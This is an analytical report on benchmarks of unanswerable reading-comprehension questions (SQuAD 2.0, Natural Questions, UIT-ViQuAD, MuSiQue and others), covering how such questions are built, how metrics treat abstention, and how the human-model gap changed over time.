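If the plausible answers worked as distractors, models and people who answered an unanswerable development question should often have chosen the span that the question's writer had marked as plausible. That span exactly matched 48.6% of BNA's wrong answers, 55.0% of DocQA's, 54.9% of DocQA + ELMo's and 46.4% of people's.

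A paragraph contains hundreds of possible spans, so this is far more agreement than chance would produce. The agreement shows which span misled readers who answered wrongly, but not how many of them would have abstained without that span. Some of the human "errors" may not be errors, since 7% of the sampled questions did have an answer. When they erred, models and people chose the same spans about equally often, but people erred much less, and the gap depends on that difference.

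### Confused questions and missing information

These are the categories that Rajpurkar and colleagues found in their sample of 100 unanswerable questions:

| Category | What the passage states | What the question asks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Some pharmacies outsource risky preparations | Which functions were never outsourced | 9% |
| Antonym | The dinosaurs' extinction let rainforests spread | Whose extinction made rainforests decline | 20% |
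| Entity swap | A figure from a third report | The figure in the fourth report | 21% |
| Mutual exclusion | A broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers | What it gave away unconditionally | 15% |
| Impossible condition | An army left a city, then came back and held it | After which battle it left for good | 4% |
| Other | A bacterium caused the Black Death | Who discovered the bacterium | 24% |
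| Has an answer after all | – | – | 7% |

Antonyms and entity swaps make up 41% of the sample, and Jia and Liang's program makes the same edits, so the type of edit can't be the whole reason human-written questions are harder. There are no scores by category for the 2018 models. In French, however, Heinrich and colleagues' base model caught only 36% of the antonym and entity-swap questions that students had written, which suggests that people make these changes less predictably than a program does.

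Yatskar sorted the unanswerable questions differently, by what might have led someone to ask them, and compared 50 random passages from the development set of each of three datasets: SQuAD 2.0, QuAC and CoQA. QuAC and CoQA contain conversations about a passage, and in QuAC the person asking cannot see the passage.

| Type | Description | SQuAD 2.0 | QuAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity salad | Nonsense built from names in the passage or invented ones | 21.3% | 5.5% |
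| False premise | The question assumes something the passage contradicts | 21.3% | 0% |
| Topic error | The question is about something the passage only mentions | 13.5% | 16.4% |
| Missing information | The passage could well have given the answer but doesn't | 16.1% | 71.2% |
| Content negation | The question asks for the opposite of a stated fact | 16.1% | 0% |
| Has an answer after all | – | 10.9% | 6.8% |

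The SQuAD 2.0 column covers 230 questions and the QuAC column covers 73. The CoQA sample had only five unanswerable questions, two of them mislabelled.

Yatskar concluded that SQuAD 2.0 mostly simulates a confused questioner, while QuAC mostly covers missing information. Someone who can't see the passage has no reason to ask which pharmacy functions were never outsourced, because that question takes close knowledge of the text.

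Models trained on one of these datasets did badly on the other. A model trained on QuAC scored 25.4 F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, where abstaining on every question scores 50.1, so it abstained on at most about half of the unanswerable questions. QuAC's questions also depend on earlier parts of a conversation, so part of the failure must have other causes.

### Questions from people who want to know the answer

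Search queries are a purer case of missing information. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2021) studied Natural Questions and TyDi QA. The TyDi QA questions came from native speakers of 11 languages who didn't know the answers. For both datasets, an annotator looked for the answer to each question in a single Wikipedia article and often found none.

Asai and Choi trained BERT to predict from the question alone whether it was answerable. They compared BERT's percentage of correct predictions with that of full question-answering models, which also had the text.

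| | Natural Questions | TyDi QA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the more common label | 58.9 | 58.2 | 50.0 |
| Model with the question only | 72.7 | 70.2 | 63.0 |
| Model with the question and the text | 82.5 | 79.4 | 94.1 |
| Agreement between two annotators | 78.9 | 86.9 | – |

They took the low 63.0 as a sign that crowdworkers had made SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions look like answerable ones. But the starting points differ. Seeing the question added 12 to 14 points over the more common label in all three datasets, so the wording gave away about as much in SQuAD 2.0 as in the others. The larger difference is in what the text added: 31 points on SQuAD 2.0, and only nine or ten on the other two. Once a strong model could compare the question with a short paragraph, it recognised nearly all of the deliberately deceptive questions. (The three full models were different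 systems, and the one for TyDi QA was only a baseline.)

Many search queries are recognisable as unanswerable because they are badly formed. Of 50 Natural Questions examples that both models classified correctly, 32% were too vague or not really questions. Others asked for a top-ten list, which a single paragraph rarely contains.

Asai and Choi also examined 450 unanswerable examples from Natural Questions by hand. The query was invalid in 38% of them, and in 51% the question was sound but no single paragraph in the article answered it. Another 3% had false premises, and 8% did have an answer that the annotators had missed. The full model wrongly treated 7% of the invalid queries as answerable, compared with 24% of the sound factual questions. One of its errors shows that plausible answers also arise by accident. When asked who sang "Angel of My Life" and given an article about the Billy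 Joel song "My Life", the model confidently answered "Billy Joel".

A separate experiment measured how much of the models' difficulty came from judging answerability. The model ETC was told whether each question in Natural Questions had a short answer, only a paragraph-length answer, or none. F1 here combines precision and recall over the answers given, so a model that always abstains gets no credit.

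| Natural Questions | Finding the paragraph | Finding the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| ETC | 75.8 | 57.4 |
| ETC, told the type of answer | 84.6 | 62.5 |
| ETC, given the right paragraph | – | 62.4 |
| ETC, given both | – | 68.3 |
| One annotator | 73.4 | 57.5 |
| 25 annotators combined | 87.2 | 75.7 |

Giving ETC the answer type cut its gap with the combined annotators from 11.4 points to 2.6 when the task was to find the right paragraph. On TyDi QA, the same information cut the baseline model's gap with human annotators from 14.7 points to 1.4. For short answers, finding the right paragraph mattered as much as having the answer type. These figures overstate how much of the gap would disappear, because the annotators weren't given this information and would presumably have scored higher with it.

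Questions of this kind are hard for models but don't necessarily produce a wide gap between models and human readers. On Natural Questions, two annotators agreed about answerability only 78.9% of the time, and the model matched the reference label more often than that. If people disagree about whether a text answers a question, adding more such questions lowers both human and model scores.

### Simple questions that SQuAD 2.0 does not prepare models for

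A model that does well on deceptive questions can still fail on very simple ones. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, took single sentences about events from news and similar text and asked where or when each event happened. An unanswerable question is "competitive" if the sentence contains the right type of information, a place or a time, that doesn't answer it, such as "Where is the loss?" for a sentence about a woman who went to Mexico after losing her seat in an election. It is "non-competitive" if the sentence contains nothing of the right type, such as "When was the arrest?" for "He was arrested for his crimes", which mentions no time.

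BERT-large was trained on SQuAD 2.0 and tested on about 240 questions of each type. The test was then repeated with a version that had first been trained on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

| F1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI first, then SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 78.4 | 79.2 |
| New sentences, answerable | 62.4 | 71.7 |
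| New sentences, competitive | 20.8 | 46.4 |
| New sentences, non-competitive | 28.5 | 75.6 |

The first model abstained on 78% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions but on only 28% of the non-competitive ones, which people can easily reject. The share of unanswerable questions doesn't affect either score, because each covers only one type. The model had apparently learned to recognise the kind of question that SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers wrote. It had not simply become more willing to answer, since it also did worse on the answerable questions.

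These results also provide the comparison that was missing for plausible answers. A plausible answer in the passage lowered the first model's score by eight points and lowered the score of the second model, which could handle the easy cases, by 29.

MNLI's neutral label, for pairs that show neither entailment nor contradiction, seems to matter. When Sulem and colleagues reduced the labels to "contradiction" and "no contradiction", the model did slightly better on SQuAD 2.0 but scored only 47.2 on the non-competitive questions.

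### Generating harder questions automatically

Unanswerable questions written by people are expensive, so several teams have tried to generate equally hard ones automatically. This is difficult because a small edit to an answerable question often leaves it answerable.

Zhu and colleagues trained their generator on pairs of SQuAD 2.0 questions, one answerable and one unanswerable. In each pair, the correct answer to the first question was also the plausible but wrong answer to the second. Given "What organization runs the public schools in Victoria?", the generator inserted "never" before "runs", whereas a crowdworker had replaced the public schools with waste management. More than half of a sample of the generator's questions relied on negation.

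In *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English*, Gautam, Zhang and Klakow (2023) returned to swapping antonyms and names, much as Jia and Liang had done. Three annotators judged questions on 100 SQuAD 2.0 paragraphs, including questions from CRQDA, a much larger generator. The last column gives BERT-large's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 after each method's questions were added to the training data. Without any added questions, its F1 was 81.2.

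| Source | Answerable by mistake | Related to the passage | Readability (1 to 3) | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' generator | 44% | 98% | 2.46 | 81.0 |
| CRQDA | 9% | 61% | 1.40 | 82.0 |
| Antonym and name swaps | 22% | 97% | 2.69 | 82.4 and 83.6 |
| Crowdworkers | 17% | 95% | 2.91 | – |

Zhu and colleagues' own raters judged 35% of the generated questions answerable, but only 5% of the human-written ones. Estimates of the answerable share of SQuAD 2.0's "unanswerable" questions range from 5% to 17%, so annotators evidently differ in how strictly they judge.

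Errors this common would make a test set unreliable. If half of the questions were labeled unanswerable and 44% of those had answers, a perfect reader would score 78. CRQDA avoids this problem mainly by producing incoherent questions, which have no answer and are presumably easy to reject.

Simple swaps were the easiest questions to detect in the 2018 control, but they helped most in training here. How hard a kind of question is to detect evidently doesn't determine how much a model learns from it. Borrowed questions were of little use for testing or training. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, they raised BERT-base's F1 by only 0.4 points, compared with 1.1 for rule-edited questions and 1.9 for questions from the generator.

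Selection can make a set of borrowed questions much harder. In *AGent*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) matched SQuAD questions with paragraphs from the whole dataset instead of a single article, which gave 975,520 candidates. They kept the roughly 89,000 that at least two of six trained models tried to answer, then filtered out those that probably had answers. Three experts checked 100 of the remaining questions and found that 6% were answerable. The figure was 5% for a second set made from the HotpotQA dataset.

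They then trained six models on SQuAD 2.0 and on the new questions, and tested each version on both. These are average F1 scores on the unanswerable questions:

| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0's questions | AGent's questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 79.2 | 49.4 |
| AGent | 29.6 | 81.4 |

Models do fairly well on the kind of unanswerable question they trained on and poorly on the other kind. The 49.4 is low partly because AGent keeps only questions that similar models got wrong, but the 29.6 doesn't reflect any such selection. The scores don't show that either kind is harder in general, and the gap that a builder measures will depend on whether the training set contains the kind of question used in the test.

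*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rewrite answerable questions and their passages in 176 ways, to introduce problems such as contradictions, false premises and missing facts. It kept a rewrite only if every model in a panel approved it. A human expert accepted 93.1% of a sample based on single passages and 88.3% of one based on several documents. The models were good at creating open contradictions and worst at creating ambiguity and leaving out a necessary fact, so an automatically generated benchmark may contain too few of the questions that real readers ask.

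### The kind of question also moves the threshold

How often language models abstain also varies greatly with the kind of question, even when they never trained on a particular benchmark. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested models on 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, in *AbstentionBench*. The proportion of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained ranged from nearly all, on a set of questions whose answers nobody knows, to almost none, on the medical dataset MediQ. Increasing the size of a Llama model from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters barely changed its average abstention rate on unanswerable questions.

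*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) kept the share of unanswerable questions at one half in four datasets: SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions, RepLiQA (questions about documents written for the purpose) and MuSiQue (matched pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions). A classifier using two language models' internal activity detected about 87% of the unanswerable questions in the dataset it was trained on. On the other datasets, this figure fell by an average of 30.2%.

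Their own method transferred better. They subtracted a model's average internal activity on answerable questions from its average on unanswerable ones, which gave a direction, and scored each new question by how far its activity lay along it. The scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions in every dataset, but the best threshold differed between datasets. When the threshold was reset for each dataset, a direction learned on one dataset performed on average only 2.6% worse on another than a direction learned on that second dataset.

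Changing the kind of unanswerable question can leave a model with the wrong threshold even if the share stays constant, so prior shift is not the only reason to reset a threshold. Resetting it would close some of the wider gap that results, without any retraining. Wrong labels would account for a little more of the gap. When Lavi and colleagues examined 100 of their method's errors, half from SQuAD 2.0 and half from Natural Questions, they judged the dataset's label to be wrong in 26.

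## Did later datasets with unanswerable questions show wider gaps?

Later datasets with unanswerable questions did not consistently show wider gaps between models and human readers. When a Vietnamese team added unanswerable questions to its dataset, the gap between people and the best system narrowed. On MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions, models scored much lower once unanswerable versions were included, but nobody measured how well people did on those. Natural Questions and TyDi QA had wide gaps, but they contained unanswerable questions from the start, so there is no earlier gap to compare. FQuAD2.0 has no human score.

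### UIT-ViQuAD before and after

The Vietnamese dataset UIT-ViQuAD offers the best comparison of results before and after unanswerable questions were added. *A Vietnamese Dataset for Evaluating Machine Reading Comprehension* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes version 1.0, whose 23,074 questions on 174 Wikipedia articles are all answerable. *VLSP 2021* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes version 2.0, which the team built for a 2021 contest. It adds 11,501 unanswerable questions, which make up 32.4% of the training set, 30.6% of the public test set and 30.1% of the private test set. Contestants could test their systems on the public set for almost three weeks, and the private set decided the ranking. The shares are similar enough that a change in the proportion of unanswerable questions between sets (prior shift) is not a concern.

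Thirteen annotators created unanswerable questions by editing half of the answerable ones until the passage no longer answered them. For example, one passage states that several parts of the Berlin Wall came down on 9 November 1989. The original question asks when some parts of the wall collapsed, and the edited one asks when it collapsed completely. The original answer serves as the plausible answer to the edited question. During training, the annotators all edited the same questions, and if more than two made the same change, they had to find another. This gave the dataset a wide range of edits.

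The public and private sets correspond to the development and test sets of version 1.0. These are the F1 scores before and after the additions, with mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, as a fixed point of comparison:

| | Development set, 1.0 | Public test, 2.0 | Test set, 1.0 | Private test, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.2 | 87.3 | 94.7 | 82.8 |
| Best system | 87.1 | 84.2 | 87.0 | 77.2 |
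| Gap | 8.1 | 3.1 | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| mBERT | 80.8 | 63.0 | 80.0 | 60.3 |
| Gap with mBERT | 14.4 | 24.3 | 14.7 | 22.5 |

The human scores for version 2.0 come from the contest's results table. The article's text pairs the same four numbers differently, which would make the human F1 on the private test 81.8. The table is almost certainly right. Two people answered about 100 questions from each test set, so each exact-match score must correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of about 200. The table's exact-match scores, 81.818 and 75.500, correspond to 162 out of 198 and 151 out of 200. The text's exact-match score of 82.85 doesn't match any such count.

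The benchmark became harder for both humans and models, but the human score fell by more than the best system's, so the gap between them shrank. The gap between humans and mBERT grew by eight to ten points. These results differ partly because the best system changed. In 2020 it was XLM-RoBERTa-large (XLM-R large), which the dataset's builders had trained themselves. In 2021 it was the winner among 24 competing teams, many of which combined several models.

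A fairer comparison uses the same model both times. In *Revealing Weaknesses of Vietnamese Language Models Through Unanswerable Questions*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) trained XLM-R large on version 2.0, and it scored 78.2 on the public test, 9.2 points below people. On version 1.0 the model had been 8.1 points below people, so the gap grew by only about one point. Their mBERT scored 66.8, nearly four points more than the organisers' own. With that score, mBERT's gap grew by six points instead of ten, which is still much more than the growth for XLM-R large, the stronger model.

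The builders also changed how they scored people. For version 1.0, they compared each person's answer with several others and kept the best match. For version 2.0, they compared it with a single reference answer chosen by majority vote, which would lower the human score even on identical questions. Each set had only about 100 questions, so chance alone could move the human score by several points, as much as either gap.

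Finally, the organisers added answerable questions that were meant to be difficult, 1,415 of them by subtraction. They make up about 15% of the answerable questions in the private test set but only 3% of those in the training set.

### When unanswerable questions raise the score

On the private test, all seven systems with separate results for answerable and unanswerable questions did better on the unanswerable ones. The last two columns show their scores reweighted for other shares of unanswerable questions.

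| System | *A* | *N* | Overall F1 (30.1%) | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vc-tus | 73.5 | 85.8 | 77.24 | 74.8 | 79.7 |
| ebisu_uit | 70.6 | 92.7 | 77.22 | 72.8 | 81.6 |
| F-NLP | 75.7 | 78.3 | 76.46 | 75.9 | 77.0 |
| UIT-MegaPikachu | 74.6 | 80.5 | 76.39 | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| UITSunWind | 74.3 | 78.7 | 75.59 | 74.7 | 76.5 |
| HN-BERT | 67.0 | 77.3 | 70.10 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| mBERT baseline | 57.4 | 67.1 | 60.34 | 58.4 | 62.3 |

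Given these responses, a larger share of unanswerable questions would have raised the score of every system listed. The unanswerable questions lifted the winner's score from 73.5 to 77.2.

They also lost points, as usual, by wrongly abstaining on answerable questions. XLM-R large had averaged 87.0 on version 1.0's test questions. If the winning system had kept that average on the old questions and scored zero on every new answerable one, its *A* would still have been 74.1, slightly higher than its actual 73.5. So if the winner was at least as good as XLM-R at finding answers, the difficult new questions can't account for the whole drop. On the public test, where Tran and colleagues measured abstentions directly, their XLM-R abstained on 11% of the answerable questions. Its calculated average on the ones it did answer was about 89.

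Tran and colleagues' results also show that the pattern in the table does not always hold on this dataset. All four of their models did slightly better on the answerable questions of the public test. XLM-R, for example, scored about 79 on those and 76 on the unanswerable ones. The two test sets contain different questions, and the contest teams may have tuned their systems to abstain more readily.

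The effect of the larger share of unanswerable questions on the gap with people is harder to determine, because the organisers did not publish separate human scores for answerable and unanswerable questions. Suppose the human sample had the same share of unanswerable questions as the full private test. If people got all of those right, they would have averaged about 75.5 on the answerable ones. They would then have led the winner by 14 points on unanswerable questions and by two on answerable ones, so a larger share would have widened the gap. If they scored only 80 on the unanswerable questions, they would have trailed by six points there and led by more than ten on the rest, so a larger share would have narrowed it. UIT-ViQuAD 2.0 shows that adding unanswerable questions does not always widen the gap between people and the best system, but it doesn't establish that the larger share caused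 the narrowing.

### A ranking that depended on ten questions

The contest also shows how much a builder's choice of share can matter to the teams. The winner, vc-tus, beat ebisu_uit by 0.02 points. It was 2.95 points better on the answerable questions and 6.81 points worse on the unanswerable ones. The two systems tie when

2.95(1 − *u*) = 6.81*u*,

or when *u* is about 30.2%. The actual share was 30.1%. About ten more unanswerable questions, in a test of 3,712, would have put ebisu_uit first if both systems had kept performing at the same rates. If fewer than about 22% of the questions had been unanswerable, F-NLP would have beaten them both.

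The winning team, vc-tus, had a mix of strengths that happened to suit a test in which three questions in ten were unanswerable. Nguyen and colleagues attributed the win to vc-tus balancing the two types of question better than the other teams, but the overall score is a weighted average, so balance alone doesn't raise it. F-NLP was the most balanced team, with only 2.7 points between its two scores, and it came third.

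### The same kind of edit, made harder

Tran and colleagues suspected that the unanswerable questions in UIT-ViQuAD 2.0 were too easy, so they made a new set from Vietnamese health news. It has 280 answerable questions and an edited, unanswerable version of each. Annotators had to find the answer to each original question themselves, and a question went into the set only if they had answered it correctly. This was meant to make them read the whole passage instead of only the sentence with the answer.

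Models trained on UIT-ViQuAD 2.0 recognised only 34% to 43% of these unanswerable questions. XLM-R's rate fell from 76% on the public test to 43%. It still averaged 81.8 F1 on the answerable questions, so unfamiliar text is not the main reason for the drop. Its overall F1 was 62.5. WikiBERT, a smaller model, scored 48.1, less than the 50 it would have got by abstaining on every question.

Some edits were much harder for the models to spot than others. XLM-R and mBERT both tried to answer 62.5% of the 40 questions in which the annotator had replaced an adverbial clause with another from the passage, but only 22.5% of the 40 with a swapped name. The result shows that similar methods can produce unanswerable questions that barely affect a model's average score or ones that lower it by 19 points. Tran and colleagues did not test people on this set, so it doesn't show how far the models were from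 human readers.

### MuSiQue and scoring by matched pairs

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset of questions that take two to four steps to answer. To answer "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", a reader has to find out that the first president was Sam Nujoma and then who succeeded him. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, most of which are distractors.

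The dataset has two versions. MuSiQue-Ans contains 24,814 answerable questions. MuSiQue-Full pairs each of these with an unanswerable copy that has the same wording but different paragraphs, so exactly half of the questions in every split are unanswerable. To make the unanswerable copy, a program picks one step and ensures that its answer doesn't appear in any of the 20 paragraphs. If it picked the first step in the example, no paragraph would mention Sam Nujoma.

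MuSiQue-Full also has a stricter scoring rule. A system must judge whether the paragraphs are sufficient for each copy of a question, and it scores 0 for the pair if either judgement is wrong. Otherwise, it receives the F1 of its answer to the answerable copy. A system that always abstains or always answers therefore scores 0, whereas always abstaining would earn 50 under SQuAD 2.0's rule.

These are the answer scores on the two test sets:

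| Model | MuSiQue-Ans | MuSiQue-Full | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all paragraphs together | 40.7 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Selects paragraphs, then answers | 52.3 | 34.8 | 17.5 |
| Works step by step, reading everything | 46.4 | 32.2 | 14.2 |
| Works step by step, selecting paragraphs | 49.0 | 32.2 | 16.8 |
| Sees only one paragraph | 35.7 | 2.3 | 33.4 |
| Sees only the question | 4.6 | 0.0 | 4.6 |

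Trivedi and colleagues included the last two models, which can't do the task properly, to find out how far a system could get by guessing. Scoring by pairs is very effective at detecting guessing. A model that sees only the question has to score 0, because the question is the same in both copies, so the model makes the same judgement for both and is wrong about one of them.

The four full models lost between 14 and 18 points, but unanswerable questions weren't the only cause, because the scoring rule changed at the same time. Suppose a model scores 50 on the answerable version. On the full version, it averages 45 on the answerable copies, because it now sometimes abstains by mistake, and it abstains on 75% of the unanswerable ones. Under SQuAD 2.0's rule, it would score the average of 45 and 75, which is 60, ten points higher than on the answerable version. Under the pair rule, if its successes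 on the two copies are unrelated, the same responses would score 45 × 0.75, or about 34, which is 16 points lower than on the answerable version. Trivedi and colleagues note that their metric is stricter but do not report the models' scores under the ordinary one.

The MuSiQue researchers did not measure a human score on MuSiQue-Full. On the answerable version, crowdworkers answered 125 questions and scored 78.0 F1, while the best model scored 49.8 on the validation set. This 28-point gap was about three times as wide as on older multi-step datasets, and unanswerable questions did not contribute to it. For the full version, one of the researchers judged whether 50 randomly chosen items were answerable and agreed with the label on 45 (90%).

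The missing human score on MuSiQue-Full can be roughly estimated. If people judge each copy correctly 90% of the time, they get both right for 81% of the pairs. With an answer score of 78.0 on those pairs, they would score about 63, which is 28 points above the best model's 34.8. The best model was 26 points behind on the test set of the answerable version, so the gap would have hardly changed. But the 90% comes from a result of 45 out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 79% to 96%, so the gap could be as narrow as 14 points or as wide as 37. MuSiQue-Full is clearly harder for models, although it is unknown whether its gap is wider.

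### Shares that no builder chose

In SQuAD 2.0, UIT-ViQuAD and MuSiQue, the approximate number of unanswerable questions was a design choice. In Natural Questions and TyDi QA, the share depends on how often an annotator could find the answer to somebody's real question in one Wikipedia article. *TYDI QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) reports that its dataset contains 204,000 question-answer pairs. According to Google, the team collected them directly in each language, without translation.

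Asai and Choi report the shares in the training data and the scores of models from around January 2021. The shares below for the evaluation data follow from their baseline, which always predicts the more common label.

| | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable, training data | 50.1% | 59.9% |
| Unanswerable, evaluation data | 41% | 58% |
| Average paragraphs per article | 131 | 41 |
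| Finding the paragraph: people / model | 87.2 / 75.8 | 79.9 / 65.2 |
| Gap | 11.4 | 14.7 |
| Finding the short answer: people / model | 75.7 / 59.3 | 70.1 / 54.3 |
| Gap | 16.4 | 15.8 |

The Natural Questions models scored within about three points of the best models at the time, but the best TyDi QA system was probably closer to human readers than the baseline model was. These gaps describe models from early 2021, not current ones. The human score for short answers in TyDi QA is also doubtful. Asai and Choi list a precision of 70.8 and a recall of 62.4, which would give an F1 of about 66 instead of 70.1 and narrow the gap to 12 points.

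The share of unanswerable questions depends on the annotation rules, even when nobody sets it in advance. In Natural Questions, an evaluation question counts as answerable if at least two of five annotators find an answer. The training questions presumably had fewer annotators and so fewer chances for someone to find an answer, which would explain why their unanswerable share is nine percentage points higher. The share also depends on the task, in both Natural Questions and TyDi QA. In Natural Questions, another 14.7% of the training questions have only a whole paragraph as an answer, so 65% have no short answer.

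The F1 used for these datasets, which gives no credit for abstaining, reverses the effect of the share. Precision is the fraction of the system's answers that are correct, and recall is the fraction of answerable questions that it answers correctly. Answering an unanswerable question lowers precision. Let *t* be the fraction of answerable questions that a system attempts, *c* the fraction it gets right, and *q* the fraction of unanswerable questions it wrongly answers. Then

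F1 = 2*c*(1 − *u*) / [(1 + *t*)(1 − *u*) + *qu*].

Suppose a system attempts 80% of the answerable questions, gets 60% right and wrongly answers 20% of the unanswerable ones.

| Share of unanswerable questions | SQuAD 2.0's average | Natural Questions' F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 67 |
| 50% | 70 | 60 |
| 80% | 76 | 46 |

As the share of unanswerable questions rises, the system's score goes up by 16 points under SQuAD 2.0's rule and down by 21 under the Natural Questions rule, even though its responses stay the same. Under the Natural Questions rule, unanswerable questions can only lower a score, for people as well as models, and whichever group answers more of them by mistake loses more. The gaps in the two score tables above, for UIT-ViQuAD and for these datasets, are therefore not comparable, even though both use F1 points.

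In conversational datasets, the share of unanswerable questions depends greatly on whether the questioner can see the passage. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) report in *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency* that about 20% of the questions in QuAC are unanswerable, compared with 1.3% in CoQA. Questioners in CoQA, unlike those in QuAC, can see the passage and rarely ask about something it leaves out. One QuAC conversation opens by asking what kind of education the politician Scott Walker had, which the text doesn't say.

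The best model that Kim and colleagues trained scored 67.7 F1 on QuAC and 83.4 on CoQA. By never abstaining, a model would lose at most 1.3 points on CoQA but about 20 on QuAC. Besides having a larger share of unanswerable questions, QuAC has more questions that ask for something other than a simple fact (more than half, compared with 38% of CoQA's). QuAC also has a measure that compares models with people one question at a time. The same model did at least as well as people on 64% of the questions, but did so on every question in only 9.3% of the conversations.

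## How long did the SQuAD 2.0 gap last, and do current language models still show one?

The gap on SQuAD 2.0 lasted less than ten months. People led the best system by 23.2 F1 points on 30 May 2018, and a system passed them on 20 March 2019. Systems trained on the dataset have stayed ahead since then, but language models without that training can still score well below people. In a 2026 study, ten small open models misjudged whether to answer so often that none could have scored more than about 79 F1, roughly ten points below people.

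### From 66.3 to 93.2 F1

Stanford's leaderboard gives the date and test scores of each system. These entries mark the main advances:

| Date | System | F1 | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2018 | DocQA + ELMo | 66.3 | 23.2 behind |
| 15 August 2018 | Reinforced Mnemonic Reader + Answer Verifier | 74.3 | 15.2 behind |
| 13 September 2018 | nlnet | 77.1 | 12.4 behind |
| 8 November 2018 | BERT | 83.1 | 6.4 behind |
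| 5 March 2019 | BERT + N-Gram Masking + Synthetic Self-Training | 89.1 | 0.3 behind |
| 20 March 2019 | BERT + DAE + AoA | 89.5 | 0.02 ahead |
| 18 September 2019 | ALBERT | 92.2 | 2.8 ahead |
| 4 June 2021 | IE-Net | 93.2 | 3.8 ahead |

The system that passed the human score came from a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company iFLYTEK. Like the table's other entries from March 2019 onwards, it was an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models. It scored 89.474 F1 against 89.452 for people, a lead equal to about two questions in a test of 8,862. It passed the human EM score on the same day. Four months later, Facebook's RoBERTa became the first single model to beat the human F1.

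IE-Net, from a Ricoh laboratory, set the last record on SQuAD 2.0. Teams kept submitting systems until at least September 2023 without beating it. The best system on SQuAD 1.1 scored 95.7. If IE-Net did no better than that on the answerable questions, it must have abstained on at least about 91% of the unanswerable ones. A similar calculation for people gave about 88%.

### Pretrained models and answer verifiers

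Pretrained models, which learn from a large body of ordinary text before being trained on any questions, made the largest difference. A single BERT model scored 83.1, six points more than nlnet had scored two months earlier. From then until a system passed the human score in March, every entry that beat 83.1 had BERT in its name. Newer pretrained models then replaced BERT, with single-model scores of 89.8 for RoBERTa, 90.9 for ALBERT and 91.4 for ELECTRA.

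Many teams also added an answer verifier to check proposed answers. In Hu and colleagues' Read + Verify system, one model proposes a span, and another compares the question with the sentence around that span to estimate whether the sentence supports the answer. The system scored 74.3 in August 2018, 3.4 points above any earlier entry. The first model had scored 71.9 on the development set without the verifier, so the verifier probably added two or three points.

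The Retrospective Reader, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, makes a quick first judgement about whether the passage answers the question. It makes a second judgement while looking for the answer, then combines the two. By the time it appeared, the pretrained models were so strong that a verifier added little:

| Pretrained model | F1 alone | F1 with a verifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 89.8 | 89.6 | −0.2 |
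| ALBERT | 90.9 | 91.4 | +0.5 |
| ELECTRA | 91.4 | 92.1 | +0.7 |

These are single models. The verifier in the last two rows is the Retrospective Reader. Different teams trained the two systems in each row, so differences this small may come from the training settings. XLNet, another pretrained model, gained 1.6 points between two submissions in 2019, neither of which lists a verifier. The leaderboard gives only overall scores, so it doesn't show whether verifiers made models abstain on more unanswerable questions or on fewer answerable ones.

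### The same models on both versions

Several systems appear on the leaderboards for both SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0, so we can see how much the newer dataset widened the gap for each. The last column gives the lowest possible *N*, assuming the system did no better on the answerable questions of SQuAD 2.0 than on SQuAD 1.1.

| Single model | F1 on 1.1 | F1 on 2.0 | Gap on 1.1 | Gap on 2.0 | Growth | Lowest possible *N* |
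|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocQA + ELMo | 85.8 | 66.3 | 5.4 | 23.2 | 17.8 | 46 |
| nlnet | 90.1 | 77.1 | 1.1 | 12.4 | 11.3 | 63 |
| BERT | 91.8 | 83.1 | −0.6 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 74 |
| XLNet (May 2019) | 95.1 | 89.1 | −3.9 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 83 |
| LUKE (April 2020) | 95.4 | 90.2 | −4.2 | −0.7 | 3.4 | 85 |

The test questions, the share of unanswerable ones and the human scores are the same in every row. Yet the growth in the gap shrinks from 17.8 points to 3.4. Most of the widening that Rajpurkar and colleagues measured therefore depended on how poorly the models of early 2018 could tell when to abstain. (Teams may have trained their systems somewhat differently for the two datasets.)

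### Why the gap closed faster than on SQuAD 1.1

The gap on SQuAD 2.0 closed in less than half the time, although it started slightly wider.

| | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest entry on the leaderboard | August 2016 | May 2018 |
| Gap at that point | 20.5 | 23.2 |
| Time until the gap had halved | 5 months | 5 months |
| Time until a system passed the human F1 | 25 months | 10 months |

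The gap between models and humans took about five months to halve on both SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0. Closing the rest took 20 months on SQuAD 1.1 but four and a half on SQuAD 2.0, where BERT arrived when the gap had just halved. On SQuAD 1.1, BERT joined the leaderboard nine days after another system had passed the human F1. So the faster progress on SQuAD 2.0 doesn't show that unanswerable questions were quick to learn, and its gap might have lasted much longer if the dataset had come out two years earlier.

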